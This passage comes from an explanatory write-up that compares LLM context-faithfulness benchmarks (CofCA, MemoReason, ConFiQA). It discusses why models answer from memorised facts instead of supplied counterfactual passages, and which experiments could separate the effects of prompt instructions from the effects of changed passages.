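Replacing the key phrases lowered GPT-4's score by 5.7 points, about a third of the 16.8-point gap in the main comparison. Rewording, which isn't supposed to change any facts, lowered it by another 2.1 points. This second drop is a small, direct sign of the third cause, that the text became harder to use. It's unclear from the study whether the questions stayed the same apart from the replaced phrases, so even this comparison may not be fully paired.

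The *CofCA* researchers don't appear to have published a reply to the criticism. Unlike *MemoReason*, their test includes a separate question for each hop. On 12.3% of the two-hop questions, GPT-4 answered both separate questions correctly but got the full question wrong, so it had the necessary facts but failed to combine them. On 25.3%, it answered the first separate question correctly but missed both the second and the full question. A matching set of separate questions about the original passages would show whether either failure becomes more common when the facts are unfamiliar.

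### Why ConFiQA found much more recall

Memory answers were rare in *MemoReason* but common in ConFiQA. The shortcut rate covers only wrong answers, unlike the memorisation ratio, but the difference remains after converting the ConFiQA results to a similar measure. On ConFiQA's single-hop questions, memory answers made up 57% to 69% of the replies that didn't give the passage answer. In *MemoReason*, they made up less than a fifth of any model's wrong answers to reasoning questions, even at the upper limit the shortcut rate allows.

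At least four differences between the tests could explain this.

| Difference | ConFiQA | *MemoReason* | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One to four facts about a real subject | Nearly all names, numbers and dates | Partial |
| Instruction | Plain prompt | Use only the document | None on the same passages |
| Models | Available in 2024 | Mostly newer | Partial |
| Answer | Usually a fact that a model could have stored | Often a calculation or inference | None |

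Bi and colleagues left the subject recognisable, so a question about Kyiv can prompt a model to recall that the city is in Europe, while a question about an invented city gives it nothing to recall. The experiment that kept real names but changed the numbers suggests that recognition alone doesn't produce much recall. But that experiment didn't give a real person a false nationality or a real city a false continent, which a model might be more likely to correct.

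Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and values, chosen at random, in steps from 10% to 90%. Accuracy fell as the share replaced rose towards half. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy was lowest, at 91.88%, with 80% replaced, then recovered to 92.30% with all of them replaced. Five of the other six models also recovered, by less than one percentage point, while OLMo-3-7B-Instruct stayed almost level.

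We would expect this pattern if a mixture of real and invented details confuses a model more than a wholly invented document does. But the recoveries are small, and the researchers don't claim that they are statistically significant or that conflicting details caused them. They also don't report shortcut rates for the partly changed documents, which would show whether the models gave more real-world answers when most of a document was still true.

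*MemoReason* tells models not to use outside knowledge and to answer "Cannot be determined" if the document doesn't settle the question. These instructions could explain much of the difference, since changing the prompt alone made some models answer from memory far less often in ConFiQA. Nobody has yet run *MemoReason* with a plain prompt to test this.

Newer models may be better at following a supplied text, but something about the tests themselves must also matter a great deal, because similar versions of Llama gave very different results in the two studies. Llama-3-8B gave the memory answer to 44.3% of ConFiQA's single-hop questions, while Llama-3.1-8B gave it to at most 3.2% of the fictitious reasoning questions in *MemoReason*.

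A model is more likely to have memorised who wrote *The Silmarillion* than how many years passed between a country's liberation and the founding of one of its councils, even if it knows both dates. If it hasn't memorised the number of years, it can't repeat it, but it might still use a remembered date in the calculation. Its answer could then match neither the original passage nor the altered one, and the shortcut rate would miss this.

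An evaluator could test the effects of the prompt and the passage separately. Running ConFiQA on current models with *MemoReason*'s instruction would show how much the prompt matters. Changing one relevant fact in a *MemoReason* document while keeping the instruction and question the same would show how much recall depends on the rest of the document being true.

The evaluator could use FiQA to get the missing scores on original passages. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) describes FiQA as a version of ConFiQA with the same questions but true passages and answers.
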